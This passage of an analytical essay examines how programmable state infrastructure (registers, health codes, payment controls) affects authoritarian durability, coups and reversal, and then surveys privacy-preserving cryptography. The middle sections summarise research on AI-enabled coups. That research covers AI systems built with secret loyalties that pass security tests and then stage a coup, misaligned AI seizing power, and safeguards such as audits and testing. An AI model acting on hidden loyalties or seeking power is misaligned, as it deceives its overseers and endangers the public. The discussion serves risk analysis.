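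In simulated crowds of 100, people joined once enough others had, and the average threshold was 25. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation. When their decisions included some randomness, all the crowds did so within about 25 rounds, and crowds of 1,000 needed only about ten. Groups of ten remained unpredictable even after 100 rounds. Large crowds produce their own instigators, so denying access to one key person is a poor defence against a city-wide protest, though it could work much better against a small group such as a strike committee.

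Neither study tests its model on a real protest. A round has no fixed length, so police who clear the square quickly may stop a crowd that would otherwise have grown. The basic model assumes that everyone can see the whole crowd. Switching off mobile internet hides the crowd from people who would have joined it, though it also gives them a new grievance. People who cannot travel to the capital can still protest where they live.

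### Officials who might change sides

Finnveden and colleagues divide rebellions into two kinds. In one, the regime's essential supporters, such as the army, launch a coup or let one succeed. In the other, the rebels win even though those supporters resist. Control points may be more useful to a ruler against disloyal supporters than against crowds.

In a state that runs on paper, a ruler who suspects that a colonel may join a coup has to call her bank, the airport and her garrison, and anyone who answers might warn her or wait to see who wins. If all these places check one register, a single entry can cancel her bank card, her permission to leave the country and her pass to the base before she wakes up. Plotters often have only a few hours to gather support, so even a short delay can make a coup fail. Russia already uses its register of controlled persons in roughly this way against foreigners,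 affecting their dealings with banks, schools and car dealers.

Plotters also face the threshold problem, since each officer wants to know that others will join. Macy and Evtushenko found that in small groups such as this, one missing person can still stop the whole group from acting. Officers may become more cautious if they know that one database entry could take away their salary and their family's home. But if a ruler cuts off a popular general, the other generals will see that the same could happen to them and may act while their own passes still work.

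Central controls protect a ruler against most insiders, but they make a few much more dangerous, because the ruler must also trust whoever edits the register. In Henan, five people used the health code against bank customers without authorisation. The leaked Russian draft software included a way to quietly hide certain men's records. A security chief with these powers could protect fellow plotters, or freeze the accounts of the ruler's bodyguards on the morning of a coup.

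### Fewer people who can refuse

Suppose a ruler's order needs 500 officials to carry it out, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If software does most of the work, so that the order needs only five people, the chance rises to about 95%.

The difference is real but smaller than this suggests, because one guard's refusal opens only one gate. Many officials also follow their colleagues, as protesters do, so they may together refuse an order that most of them hate. Automation still removes the people who see the passenger and leaves a small group who see only the entry on a screen.

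Today's control points automate refusal, while force still requires people, as the beatings of depositors in Zhengzhou showed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe what could happen if AI did the work of the police and soldiers too. In the past, someone who wanted to seize or keep power illegally needed the cooperation of many people. They see three ways that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need:

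- Military and government leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- People who lead AI projects could build systems with secret loyalties. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
- A few officials could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking, and use them to build up power until they could stage a coup.

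A small group could also do any of these things in an established democracy. Proposed safeguards include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the most capable systems, and buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers.

Programmable infrastructure would make such a coup easier to complete. A group that seized a capital would normally have to persuade banks, railways and phone companies to obey it. If they all followed a central register, the group would only need to control the register. AI would replace the people who use force, while programmable infrastructure would make everyone else's cooperation less necessary.

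### A system that outlives its builders

A regime's successors may keep its control system for practical reasons. Politicians dislike writing off a project that cost billions, and a replacement would cost money too. Over time, useful services come to rely on the same checks. A hospital may confirm appointments through the state's identity register, and the tax office may use it to pay refunds. Meanwhile, the alternatives disappear as railways close ticket offices and banks remove cash machines. A reforming government could quickly delete every entry made for political reasons, but it might need years to rebuild ways to travel or pay without the register.

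Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, similarly argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI in general becomes harder to withdraw as it becomes part of government and daily life, and that governments will eventually treat it as "too big to fail", as they did the banks in 2008. The comparison with banks fits a national payment platform better than a face-recognition gate at a housing compound, which a manager could replace with a lock and key.

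The new government may also want to keep the system to restrain its enemies, perhaps including officials of the old regime.

A control system can outlast the regime that built it. If it passes to a new government after a revolution, it failed to protect the old one, but it can still change how often the country returns to authoritarian rule. Suppose a democracy has a 1% chance each year of becoming an autocracy, and an autocracy has a 4% chance of becoming a democracy. In the long run, the country spends 1/(1+4), or 20%, of its time under autocracy. If inherited controls make it easier both to seize power and to keep it, raising the first chance to 2% and lowering the second to 2%, the share rises to 50%, even though no single regime is locked in.

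### Why the machinery may fail its owner

Rulers would still need engineers to patch the software, repair the barriers and restore databases after a crash, and those engineers could strike, leak secrets or work slowly. This constraint weakens as automation improves, because paying a few hundred engineers well is much cheaper than rewarding the 200,000 officials who visited homes in Xinjiang. But an engineer's mistake could stop a whole city from buying food. That would anger the regime's supporters as well as its opponents, and this kind of indiscriminate blocking brings people out to protest.

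A central system also gives foreign enemies one place to attack. Iran's authorities are believed to have used Tehran's traffic cameras to identify protesters and opponents. In February 2026 Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in an airstrike on his residence. The Financial Times then reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Israel had gained access to the cameras years earlier and used them to track the bodyguards of Khamenei and other top officials (The Times of Israel, *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, 2026). According to The Week's *Israel spent years hacking Iran's traffic cameras to monitor Khamenei's movement* (2026), the report said that nearly all the city's traffic cameras were compromised and that encrypted footage went to Israeli servers. Israel had also gained access to mobile phone networks.

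The details come from anonymous sources, and killing a leader does not by itself end a regime. Still, the report is strong evidence that a surveillance network can help people who are trying to kill its owner. Russia's security services apparently saw the same risk. *Putins panik* (Stenlund, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that they temporarily shut down parts of a camera system that protects Putin and his inner circle, reviewed it, and disconnected it completely from the internet before turning it back on.

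A national control system is hard to isolate because ticket offices, banks and shops have to be able to reach its register, and each connection is a possible way in. A ruler could divide the system among several agencies so that nobody could capture all of it at once. But each agency could then refuse an order, delay it or tip off the target, and the ruler would lose much of the advantage of automation.

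Veitch goes further and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, for four reasons:

- AI tools cross borders easily, so every state becomes more vulnerable to hacking.
- Governments keep people in line with threats of punishment, but nobody can imprison an AI agent.
- An AI agent can only imitate loyalty to a nation or a party.
- Autocracies that rely on economic growth for their legitimacy will face booms, busts and large numbers of redundant, resentful workers.

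The point about hacking has the best support, as the case of Iran shows, though democracies are vulnerable to it too. Punishment matters less than Veitch suggests, because a ruler can retrain or delete a disobedient program if somebody notices the disobedience. The software also doesn't have to feel loyalty as long as it behaves reliably. To make it reliable, Finnveden and colleagues suggest measures such as testing AI systems in simulated crises, resetting them to an earlier tested state and letting many slightly different copies vote on decisions. However, voting removes only random faults, and AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

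Unemployment could help or hurt the ruler. Redundant workers have more reason and more time to protest, but they can no longer threaten to strike if machines do their jobs. A ruler whose income came from automated factories could ignore them, or pay them a benefit that stopped working whenever they attended a protest.

Someone who takes power with the help of AI also has to trust it. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that such a person could not easily use humans to control the AI at the same time, which would make it much easier for misaligned systems, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, to seize power. This serious risk to the dictator would not make the population safer. Finnveden and colleagues also think that misaligned AI will probably end up in control if people keep building more capable AI without learning to control it.

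*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the opposite case, listing takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI as a separate danger from takeover by AI itself. Reliable AI would solve the ruler's problem with disloyal staff, so the claim that AI weakens autocracies is strongest while AI is powerful enough for rulers to depend on but too unreliable for them to trust.

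### What lock-in would take

Finnveden and colleagues describe circumstances in which an institution could stay stable for millions of years, though they do not claim that all of them are necessary. For an authoritarian regime, the circumstances would be these:

- The regime's goals survive its founders. AI systems that store those goals in detail, in many copies and places, could apply them to situations the founders never imagined.
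- AI does every job the regime needs to survive, including the work of soldiers and engineers, and its goals do not drift.
- No foreign power can intervene. The regime has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps as some form of world government.
- The regime watches everyone closely enough to stop anybody from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.
- The regime can rebuild after any disaster that does not strike the whole world at once.

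Today's control points help with surveillance but do little to meet the other conditions for lasting stability. China and Russia, for example, both have ageing leaders, human soldiers and foreign rivals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lasting stability would be technically feasible once AI can do everything people can, but do not estimate how likely it is. They are less certain about preventing drift from an institution's goals than about storing those goals or defending a dominant institution.

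Repeated periods of autocracy could also lead to lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will eventually enter one. Suppose each year of autocracy carries a 0.1% chance that the regime becomes permanent. Within 1,000 years, a country that spends 20% of its time under autocracy then has about an 18% chance of permanent autocracy, and one that spends half its time there has about a 39% chance. These figures are too high if a democracy can also become permanent, because that would rule out later autocracy.

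The more urgent possibility is that control points keep a regime in power until better AI arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. An unpopular regime with a 15% chance of falling each year would have a 20% chance of surviving ten years. If controls cut the yearly risk to 8%, its chance of surviving would rise to 43%. Controls that could never hold a population down for a century might therefore need to work for only a decade, after which AI could replace the supporters who might have turned against the ruler.

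Fast progress could also bring the regime down sooner. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could speed up the social and technological changes that cause wars and major shifts in power, so a single year might bring a great deal of turmoil. They expect this to give leaders a selfish reason to seek much greater stability. Even a ruler with no interest in the distant future might need it to stay safe until old age.

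## What the record shows about durability and reversal

Nearly all studies that try to measure whether digital control helps regimes survive are about surveillance or censorship. Very little of this work tests what happens when a government refuses people tickets, payments or entry, so it bears only indirectly on whether such refusals entrench a regime. A few well-documented cases in which a government gave up a system of control help to show what makes that possible.

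### How often autocracies fall

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, came closest to measuring a regime's yearly chance of removal. They built an index from expert ratings of how far each government censored, monitored and shut down social media, filtered and shut down the internet, and ran its own alternatives to social media. They compared this index with the collapse of autocracies from 2001 to 2017, leaving out regimes that fell to foreign invasion. In those years 41 regimes collapsed, an average yearly risk of 3.7%.

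Regimes that scored one unit higher on the index, a little more than a standard deviation, had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. The study also found that coups ended about a third of the autocracies that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16%. From 2001 to 2017, coups ended only about 9%, while protests and elections were the most common causes at 23% each. The table shows what these figures would mean for a regime's chance of lasting.

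| Regime | Yearly risk | Still in power after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average autocracy | 3.7% | 15% |
| One unit more digital repression | 2.4% | 30% |
| Average, but protests never succeed | 2.8% | 24% |
| Average, but protests and elections never succeed | 2.0% | 36% |

The last two rows assume that other causes of collapse would not become more common. Even under that assumption, a ruler who could block every protest and every electoral defeat would probably not last fifty years.

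Factors other than digital repression may explain the whole 1.3-point difference. For example, a rich one-party state could be both stable and good at censorship. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for income, regime type and technical capacity, but they found an effect close to zero when they tested whether individual regimes became safer after increasing digital repression. The difference between regimes also lost statistical significance when they used two other standard methods. The near-zero result is not strong evidence, because with only 41 collapses among about 90 regimes, a real effect of moderate size could easily go undetected.

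The evidence on protest is firmer. An autocracy had a 58% chance of facing at least one anti-government protest in a given year, and that chance fell by 4 to 6 percentage points after a regime raised its digital repression by one unit. Digital repression may mostly prevent protests that the regime would have survived anyway, which would explain why protests fell without any clear gain in regime survival.

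### Face recognition and protest in China

Chinese police buy more face recognition after unrest, so a simple comparison of cities could wrongly suggest that the software causes protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using the weather. They counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020, and found police purchases in a database of almost three million government contracts. An algorithm then used 18 weather measures to identify the local conditions that made unrest more likely, mostly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether such weather led to less unrest where the police already had more face recognition.

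A one-standard-deviation increase in police face recognition cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and the same increase in both software and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no difference. Face recognition that banks, hospitals and schools had bought also made no difference, which suggests that the police software mattered, not just the city's wealth or competence.

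Purchases of the software, unlike the weather, were not random, so police forces that bought it may also have improved in ways the researchers did not measure. In average weather the software had almost no effect on unrest. Fewer demonstrations in a city do not prove that the party is harder to remove, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

Unrest led the police to buy more face recognition in the next quarter, and firms that won their first such contracts had released about 49% more software two years later. This cycle could entrench the party over time. In the year after a purchase, police forces hired fewer people and put a larger share of recruits in desk jobs. This is evidence for the worry that automation reduces the number of people who could refuse an order, although the forces were still hiring.

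A 2026 conference paper, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, supports the distinction between cameras and software with much more data. It links 136,330 protests to cameras located using 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more face-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved 200 to 400 metres away. The paper's explanation is that cameras make people careful about where they stand, while face recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. The city-level result is an association, so a causal reading depends on the weather study.

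The cycle may also operate across borders. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home, and that their institutions tend to decline around the same time. The imports could be a symptom of the decline rather than a cause, since a government that was already becoming more authoritarian might both buy surveillance AI and weaken its institutions.

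### Arrests, and effects that fade

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines Golden Shield, a national police project that connects population databases to identity scanners at control points in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. An official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The railway still sells the petitioner the ticket, which it would refuse to a court debtor, so officers have to intervene in person.

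Xu compared counties that received the system early with counties that received it later. After the first phase, local spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose about 4% to 12% more in the early counties, depending on the method. The second phase brought street cameras to 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Each of these counties then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. That is only about 60 extra known detentions a year across all the pilot counties, though human rights groups' lists certainly miss many.

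Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the new system. Xu argues that a government that cannot identify its opponents has to buy the goodwill of the whole population, and that surveillance lets it arrest a few people instead. If that is right, surveillance also harms people who never think of protesting.

By 2017 the pilot counties no longer detained more people than the other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents or that people may have learned to hide, but could not tell which explanation was right. The two explanations have opposite implications for a regime's safety.

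Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, found a similar decline in everyday obedience. They combined fieldwork with two Chinese surveillance pilots that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people considerably more compliant at first, but the effect weakened as they got used to it, and adding more surveillance did not bring it back. Some of the early rise may have come from people giving interviewers safe answers because they had just noticed the new cameras.

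Surveillance could even encourage dissent. Nandong's theoretical model in *State surveillance and collective dissent* shows that people may fear a well-informed government because they expect it to repress more, but that surveillance can also help citizens who have access to public information coordinate.

A government can also watch the officials it relies on. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, on China's grid workers, who monitor households and settle local disputes. Many now carry phones that track their location, and they must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Using 51,611 government contracts, Zhang's team found a statistically significant drop in protests in cities that monitored these workers digitally. The drop is unlikely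 to be due to chance, but it may not be large, and cities that buy such tools may also be tightening control in other ways.

A grid worker who sympathises with a neighbour can skip a visit and invent a report. Tracking workers makes this harder, so a government can gain some of the reliability of an automated system while still using people.

### The end of the health code

On 7 December 2022, less than two weeks after protests against lockdowns had spread across China, the central government told local authorities to stop checking health codes except in places such as hospitals, nursing homes and schools. Senior officials attributed the change to the latest variant being weaker. The government tightened its control of critics even as it gave up this control of everyone's movement. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed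 discussion of the protests.

A separate app that showed which cities a phone had recently been in went offline on 13 December, and the three state telecoms companies promised to delete its records. In March 2023 the city of Wuxi said it had destroyed more than a billion pieces of personal data from its Covid systems, with outside auditors and notaries as witnesses. Shanghai kept its code as a general pass for city services. Nobody outside the government can check whether the police or other agencies kept copies of what the cities deleted.

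The code was technically easy to drop because it was an extra step at the doors of shops and stations that had worked without it. When guards stopped asking for it, nothing had to be rebuilt. It would probably be almost as easy to bring back, since the identity numbers, phones and payment apps are still in use. The government would mainly have to put the guards back at the doors and persuade the public to put up with them, which might be difficult after 2022.

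### South Africa's passes

For decades, South Africa used paper documents to control the movement of its Black majority. A 1952 law, officially an act for the "abolition of passes", replaced several older documents with one reference book containing a photograph and a record of the holder's employment and permits. Black men over 16, and later women, had to carry it. Black people without a permit or a recognised right to live in a town could stay there for only 72 hours. The authorities prosecuted about 17 million people under the pass laws between 1916 and the early 1980s.

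The system never worked as its designers intended. The historian Keith Breckenridge has described how the central bureau in Pretoria, which was supposed to hold every Black adult's fingerprints, could not keep up with the paperwork. People forged or borrowed pass books, bribed officials, or lived in towns illegally and accepted arrest as a consequence of working there. Protest brought only brief relief. In March 1960, after police killed 69 people at a demonstration against passes in Sharpeville, the government suspended pass arrests, then resumed them within two weeks.

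The apartheid government itself repealed the pass laws in 1986. Employers wanted a settled urban workforce, millions of people were living in the towns despite the laws, and the constant arrests were expensive and damaged the country's reputation abroad. The courts had already slightly weakened the system by ruling in 1980 and 1983 that some workers' families and long-serving migrant workers could stay in towns.

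South Africa's repeal of its pass laws left much of apartheid in place. The government kept its racial population register and its law on separate residential areas until 1991, and it still treated many people as foreigners because it had assigned them to "homelands" that it called independent. The repeal took effect on 1 July 1986, less than three weeks after the government declared a national state of emergency, under which police detained thousands of people without trial. As in China in 2022, the government eased general restrictions on movement while it pursued organised opponents.

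South Africa repealed its pass laws in 1986, and white minority rule lasted another eight years, so by then the laws were not the only thing sustaining it. They may have prolonged it in earlier decades by keeping people apart and short of money, but there is no comparable country without pass laws to test this against.

### Australia's cashless card

Before Australia's May 2022 election, the Labor Party promised to abolish the cashless debit card. About 17,000 people were on the card. Labor won, and in June the auditor-general reported that the responsible department had not shown that the scheme was meeting its objectives. The new government passed the repeal in September, and the programme closed in March 2023.

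Australia's benefits card was cheap to run once it existed, and ending it did not require riots or large-scale evasion. But the new government kept the underlying policy of compulsory restrictions on how people spend their benefits, which began in the Northern Territory in 2007. Most of the people who remained under the restrictions there were Indigenous.

### Cameras and killing in Iran

Iran's police announced in April 2023 that they would use cameras to identify women who broke the rules on wearing the hijab. When a woman was in a car, they used the number plate to find the owner and sent a warning by text message. For repeated offences, they could order the owner to leave the car parked for a set period, or seize it. By mid-June the police said they had sent almost a million warnings and 133,000 parking orders, seized 2,000 cars, and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts.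 They also closed businesses that served unveiled women, including about 150 in a single day that April. An official app later let approved members of the public report cars.

Physical enforcement lagged far behind automated enforcement. Software could send a million messages at almost no cost, but the police seized only about one car for every 500 warnings. Women kept going out unveiled, and by 2025 this had become an ordinary sight in Tehran.

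Parliament tried to close the gap with a law that could have denied women services such as passports and driving licences if they did not pay their fines. The law was due to take effect in December 2024, but Iran's Supreme National Security Council stopped it, apparently because it feared another uprising, while the cameras and the older rules stayed in place.

The uprising still came at the end of December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike over the collapse of the currency. Within two weeks people were demonstrating in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe these as the largest protests since 1979, with millions of people on the streets, and attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. Most of the killing took place on 8 and 9 January 2026.

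The death toll is still disputed. The Iranian government acknowledged just over 3,100 deaths, including members of the security forces. HRANA, a US-based human rights group, had confirmed about 7,000 by February and was examining thousands more. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000, a figure that other reports have attributed to unnamed health officials. HRANA counts only deaths it can verify, in a country where the authorities cut communications and pressured families, so the real number is very probably higher than 7,000. The highest estimates are possible but remain unconfirmed.

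Cameras neither prevented the uprising nor put it down, but an internet shutdown did help the government. It cut off almost all access on the evening of 8 January, which made it harder for crowds to coordinate and for the world to see the shooting. This fits another finding by Frantz and colleagues, that autocracies torture and kill more when they increase digital repression, so the technology seems to complement violence rather than replace it.

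There is much less evidence about individual phone lines and bank accounts since the uprising. The authorities cut internet access again when the war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February. Some officials and favoured users already had "white" SIM cards, which bypass the filters that apply to everyone else. In 2025 journalists and activists reported that their own SIM cards had stopped working without any court order, and that officials wanted them to post in support of the government to regain service. If these accounts are right, Iran can already cut off service to a chosen individual, which is more like a ticket ban than camera surveillance. In January 2026 prosecutors also moved to seize the property of some café owners and public figures who had backed the protests, but that doesn't require programmable infrastructure.

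### Conditions that went with reversal

Some of these systems are well known partly because they ended, so the cases are not a fair sample for judging how often governments give up control. In Russia, for example, lists of approved websites began as an emergency measure against drones and became routine. But the reversals have some things in common.

In each case, the controls hurt people whom the rulers needed or had reason to fear. Zero-Covid damaged the whole Chinese economy, and South African employers wanted workers who could stay in town. Iran's security council had seen in 2022 that a dispute over the hijab could start nationwide protests. Australian voters could remove the government. Controls seem to last longer when they fall on a group that the rulers can safely ignore. Australia kept its spending restrictions mainly for Indigenous people, and there is no sign that China, Israel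 or Russia has dismantled the systems that sort Uyghurs, Palestinians in Hebron and migrant workers.

The older arrangements also still worked. Chinese shops could let people in without a check, Australian benefits could go into ordinary bank accounts, and South African workers needed no new document to board a bus. Ending each system mostly meant ending its checks, which would not be enough for a payment platform that had replaced cash.

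Courts had little to do with these reversals, apart from the two South African rulings. In Canada, the government gave up its power to freeze protesters' accounts long before a judge ruled against it.

Automation weakens one of these conditions. Part of the case against the pass laws was the expense of police, courts and prisons for hundreds of thousands of arrests a year. A station barrier that automatically refused Black workers would have cost very little to run, and a forged passbook would not have been enough to get past it. The government would have had one less reason to repeal the laws in 1986, though the country's factories would still have needed the workers.

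## Technical designs that preserve a way round or a way back

Digital checks defeat most forgeries of the kind South Africans relied on, so people can now usually get round a refusal only if the system's designers have provided a way. Cryptographers worked out many of the techniques for providing one in the 1980s. All of them have drawbacks, and a hostile operator can defeat most of them, some secretly within minutes and others only slowly and in public.

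### Coins the bank signs without seeing

A bank that processes card payments knows who paid whom, and a government can use that record to find everyone who gave money to a strike fund. In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, Chaum (1983) wanted electronic payments to protect privacy while still addressing criminal use. He proposed that a bank could sign a digital coin without seeing it, much as someone can sign the outside of a carbon-lined envelope and leave a signature on the slip inside.

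The digital version uses arithmetic in which only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n matters, written "mod n". The bank publishes n and a second number, e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power d, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives back the original number. With n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a withdrawal and a payment go like this:

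1. Anna's phone picks a coin, 5, and a secret blinding factor, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 mod 33, and sends the 7 to the bank.
2. The bank takes €1 from Anna's account, signs the 7 by calculating 7⁷ mod 33 = 28, and returns the 28.
3. The phone divides by the blinding factor. The result, 14, is the bank's signature on the coin.
4. Anna gives a shop the coin and the signature. The shop calculates 14³ mod 33, gets 5, and knows that the signature is genuine.
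5. The shop sends both numbers to the bank, which checks that nobody has spent coin 5 before and pays the shop €1.

Step 3 works because raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 7 gives back the original number, so the 2³ that Anna's phone multiplied in becomes 2.

The bank's record of Anna's withdrawal contains only 7 and 28. If she had picked coin 13 and blinding factor 4, the bank would have seen the same two numbers, so it cannot tell from its record which coin she holds. Real systems use an n hundreds of digits long, because anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out d. Real coins must also follow a recognisable pattern. Otherwise a forger could choose 6 as a signature, cube it to get 18, and present 18 as a coin.

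Once Anna has withdrawn her coins, the bank cannot block them, because it does not know which ones are hers. But it can refuse to let her withdraw coins in the first place, and it can refuse deposits from the strike fund, which has to identify itself when it deposits them. And if Anna was the only customer who withdrew money that morning, the next coin deposited is probably hers.

A hostile bank could try to mark Anna's coins by signing them with a different secret number. If her phone checks signatures against the same published numbers as everyone else's, it would detect this, because cubing the signature would no longer give 5. The bank's easiest option is to stop honouring blind coins next month, but it would have to announce this publicly, and customers would have a few weeks to spend what they hold.

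### Paying without a connection

The shop in this example needs to reach the bank, because otherwise Anna could copy the numbers 5 and 14 and spend the same coin in ten shops. *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, by Chaum, Fiat and Naor, describes a way to keep honest payers anonymous while identifying anyone who spends a coin more than once.

As a simplified example, suppose Anna's account number is 58. Her phone splits it into two random-looking numbers that add up to 58, such as 21 and 37, and locks both inside the coin. It does this 20 times with different pairs. When Anna pays, the shop chooses at random which half of each pair she has to unlock. A single payment reveals 20 halves, which don't identify her. If she spends the coin again, the second shop will almost certainly ask for the other half of at least one pair, because the chance that both shops make the same 20 choices is about one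 in a million. The bank can then add the two halves and get 58. To check that customers put their real account numbers in, the bank makes each phone prepare many coins and opens half of them at random before signing the rest.

The bank learns who cheated only after the money has gone, and a thief using Anna's phone would leave her number behind. Practical systems therefore usually keep the balance on a tamper-resistant chip that prevents the same money from being spent twice. Japan's Suica travel card works this way. Travellers can buy one with cash without giving a name, and the station gate deducts the fare from the balance on the card.

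Chips can be hacked, so designers also limit how much each one can hold. With a limit of €500, a criminal who learned to forge balances would need 2,000 wallets to hold €1 million. Each chip can enforce the limit itself, so the limit needs no central record, unlike the proposed cap on digital euro holdings. But the limit restricts how long offline money can protect anyone. At €20 a day, €500 would last 25 days, enough to buy food throughout the Canadian account freezes of 2022 but not to pay most mortgages.

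The proposed digital euro includes an offline version in which only the payer and the payee would know the details of a payment. An operator could undermine any such scheme with an update that makes the chip contact a server every week. The operator could then disable the chip through the server, which would block payments a few days late. Cards that cannot receive updates avoid this, but nobody can repair a flaw in them.

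### Proving one fact

A gate cannot check people against a list of names if it does not identify them. At many control points, Lessig's credential that proves a single fact would be enough. *Digital identity wallets* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), explains selective disclosure, which lets a phone prove one fact without revealing the rest.

The usual method relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that anyone can calculate from the data but nobody can turn back into it. The issuer, usually a government office, adds a random number to each fact about Anna, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. When she goes to a bar, her phone shows the signed list, the fact that she is over 18, and the random number for that fact. The bar calculates the hash and checks that it is on the list. Without the random numbers, a bar could work out her date of birth by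 hashing all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and seeing which hash was on the list.

But Anna shows the same signed list every time, so it works like a serial number. Two bars that compare records can tell they had the same customer. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)* that if the issuer keeps copies of the lists and a bar passes one on, the issuer can work out where she went.

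Governments need to cancel stolen credentials. If the bar checks a central register to see whether Anna's is still valid, whoever runs the register also learns where she is and can refuse her on the spot. Credentials stored on the phone with a short expiry date avoid this check, but Anna must keep going back to the issuer for new ones.

Issuers can prevent bars from comparing records by giving each phone a batch of single-use credentials. Bormann and Lehmann (2026) point out in *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* that this burdens issuers and phones, and that a malicious issuer can still trace every use. Frequent renewal also gives the issuer more opportunities to exclude someone. If Anna gets 30 credentials at a time and uses three a day, she needs a new batch every ten days, and the issuer can shut her out by refusing to supply one.

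Zero-knowledge proofs solve the tracking problem much better. Anna's phone proves that it holds a valid signature on "over 18" without showing the signature, and each proof looks different, so even an issuer that works with the bar learns nothing. Bormann and Lehmann say practical methods have existed for 25 years. They roughly estimate that the fastest takes about 10 milliseconds, but it needs a type of signature that the secure chips in phones don't support. Versions that work with existing chips take about 400 milliseconds, which is still quick enough for most doors.

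None of this cryptography stops an operator from reprogramming the bar's reader to demand a name.

### The EU's wallet in December 2026

The EU's digital identity wallet is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. A 2024 law requires every member state to offer a free, optional phone app for identity documents, and prohibits the technical framework from allowing anyone to track or link the app's use without the user's explicit permission. As an example of this standard, AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, writes in an open letter that if somebody uses the wallet to prove their age to a pornography site, neither the government nor the site should be able to trace it.

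Most Europeans cannot yet use the EU digital identity wallet. Member states must deliver one by 24 December 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). A Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) said that practically no country would meet the deadline. The two statements may differ because the European Commission is still writing the certification requirements, so existing apps may not count yet.

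The wallet's design allows selective disclosure but does not meet the law's standard on tracking because, as the EDPS explains, the technical standards the Commission chose leave unique values in every credential. The Commission has so far left out zero-knowledge proofs, reportedly because the technology was immature, unstandardised and poorly suited to current phones. Bormann and Lehmann list two versions of these proofs under consideration for a second generation of the wallet. The German interior ministry's architecture, set out in BMI's *Privacy requirements*, also leaves out zero-knowledge proofs.

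The EDPS would have preferred to delay the project until it had full privacy protection, or at least to have the wallet designed for easy upgrading later. The second option is risky because once thousands of shops and offices have bought readers for the first version, they will have little reason to replace them.

Services that use the EU's digital identity wallet must register the data they intend to request, but a wallet can block excessive requests only if it can see what the service registered. *Five problems the Commission must fix in the EU Wallet*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, complained in March 2026 that the Commission's drafts made optional the certificates that wallets need for this check. A company could register in a country that does not issue them and then request excessive data across the EU. Germany, France and Spain were among the countries that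 later demanded mandatory certificates, according to the group's *EU digital identity*.

The group also objected to a compulsory facial image in every wallet. In June member states reached a compromise that lets each country decide whether users may decline the image, as Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet biometric compromise draws privacy concerns* reported. In countries that do not allow this, the wallet will contain a facial image even though it was meant to let people prove a single fact without showing their face.

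### Matching on the phone

The Covid pandemic produced a rare natural comparison between two designs for warning people who had been near an infected person.

Apple and Google built Covid-19 exposure notification into their phone operating systems in 2020. Each phone broadcast a random number over Bluetooth, changed it about every 15 minutes, and stored the numbers it received from other phones for two weeks. People who tested positive could choose to upload the keys that had generated their phones' numbers. Every other phone downloaded those keys and checked for matches itself. The server had no record of who had met whom, and the system did not use location.

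Singapore's TraceTogether app, launched in March 2020, also exchanged changing codes over Bluetooth and stored them on the phone. But the health ministry had issued the codes and could turn them back into phone numbers once somebody uploaded a log. The government had assured the public it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined the programme, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under ordinary criminal procedure law, and it emerged that they had already sought it in a murder case.

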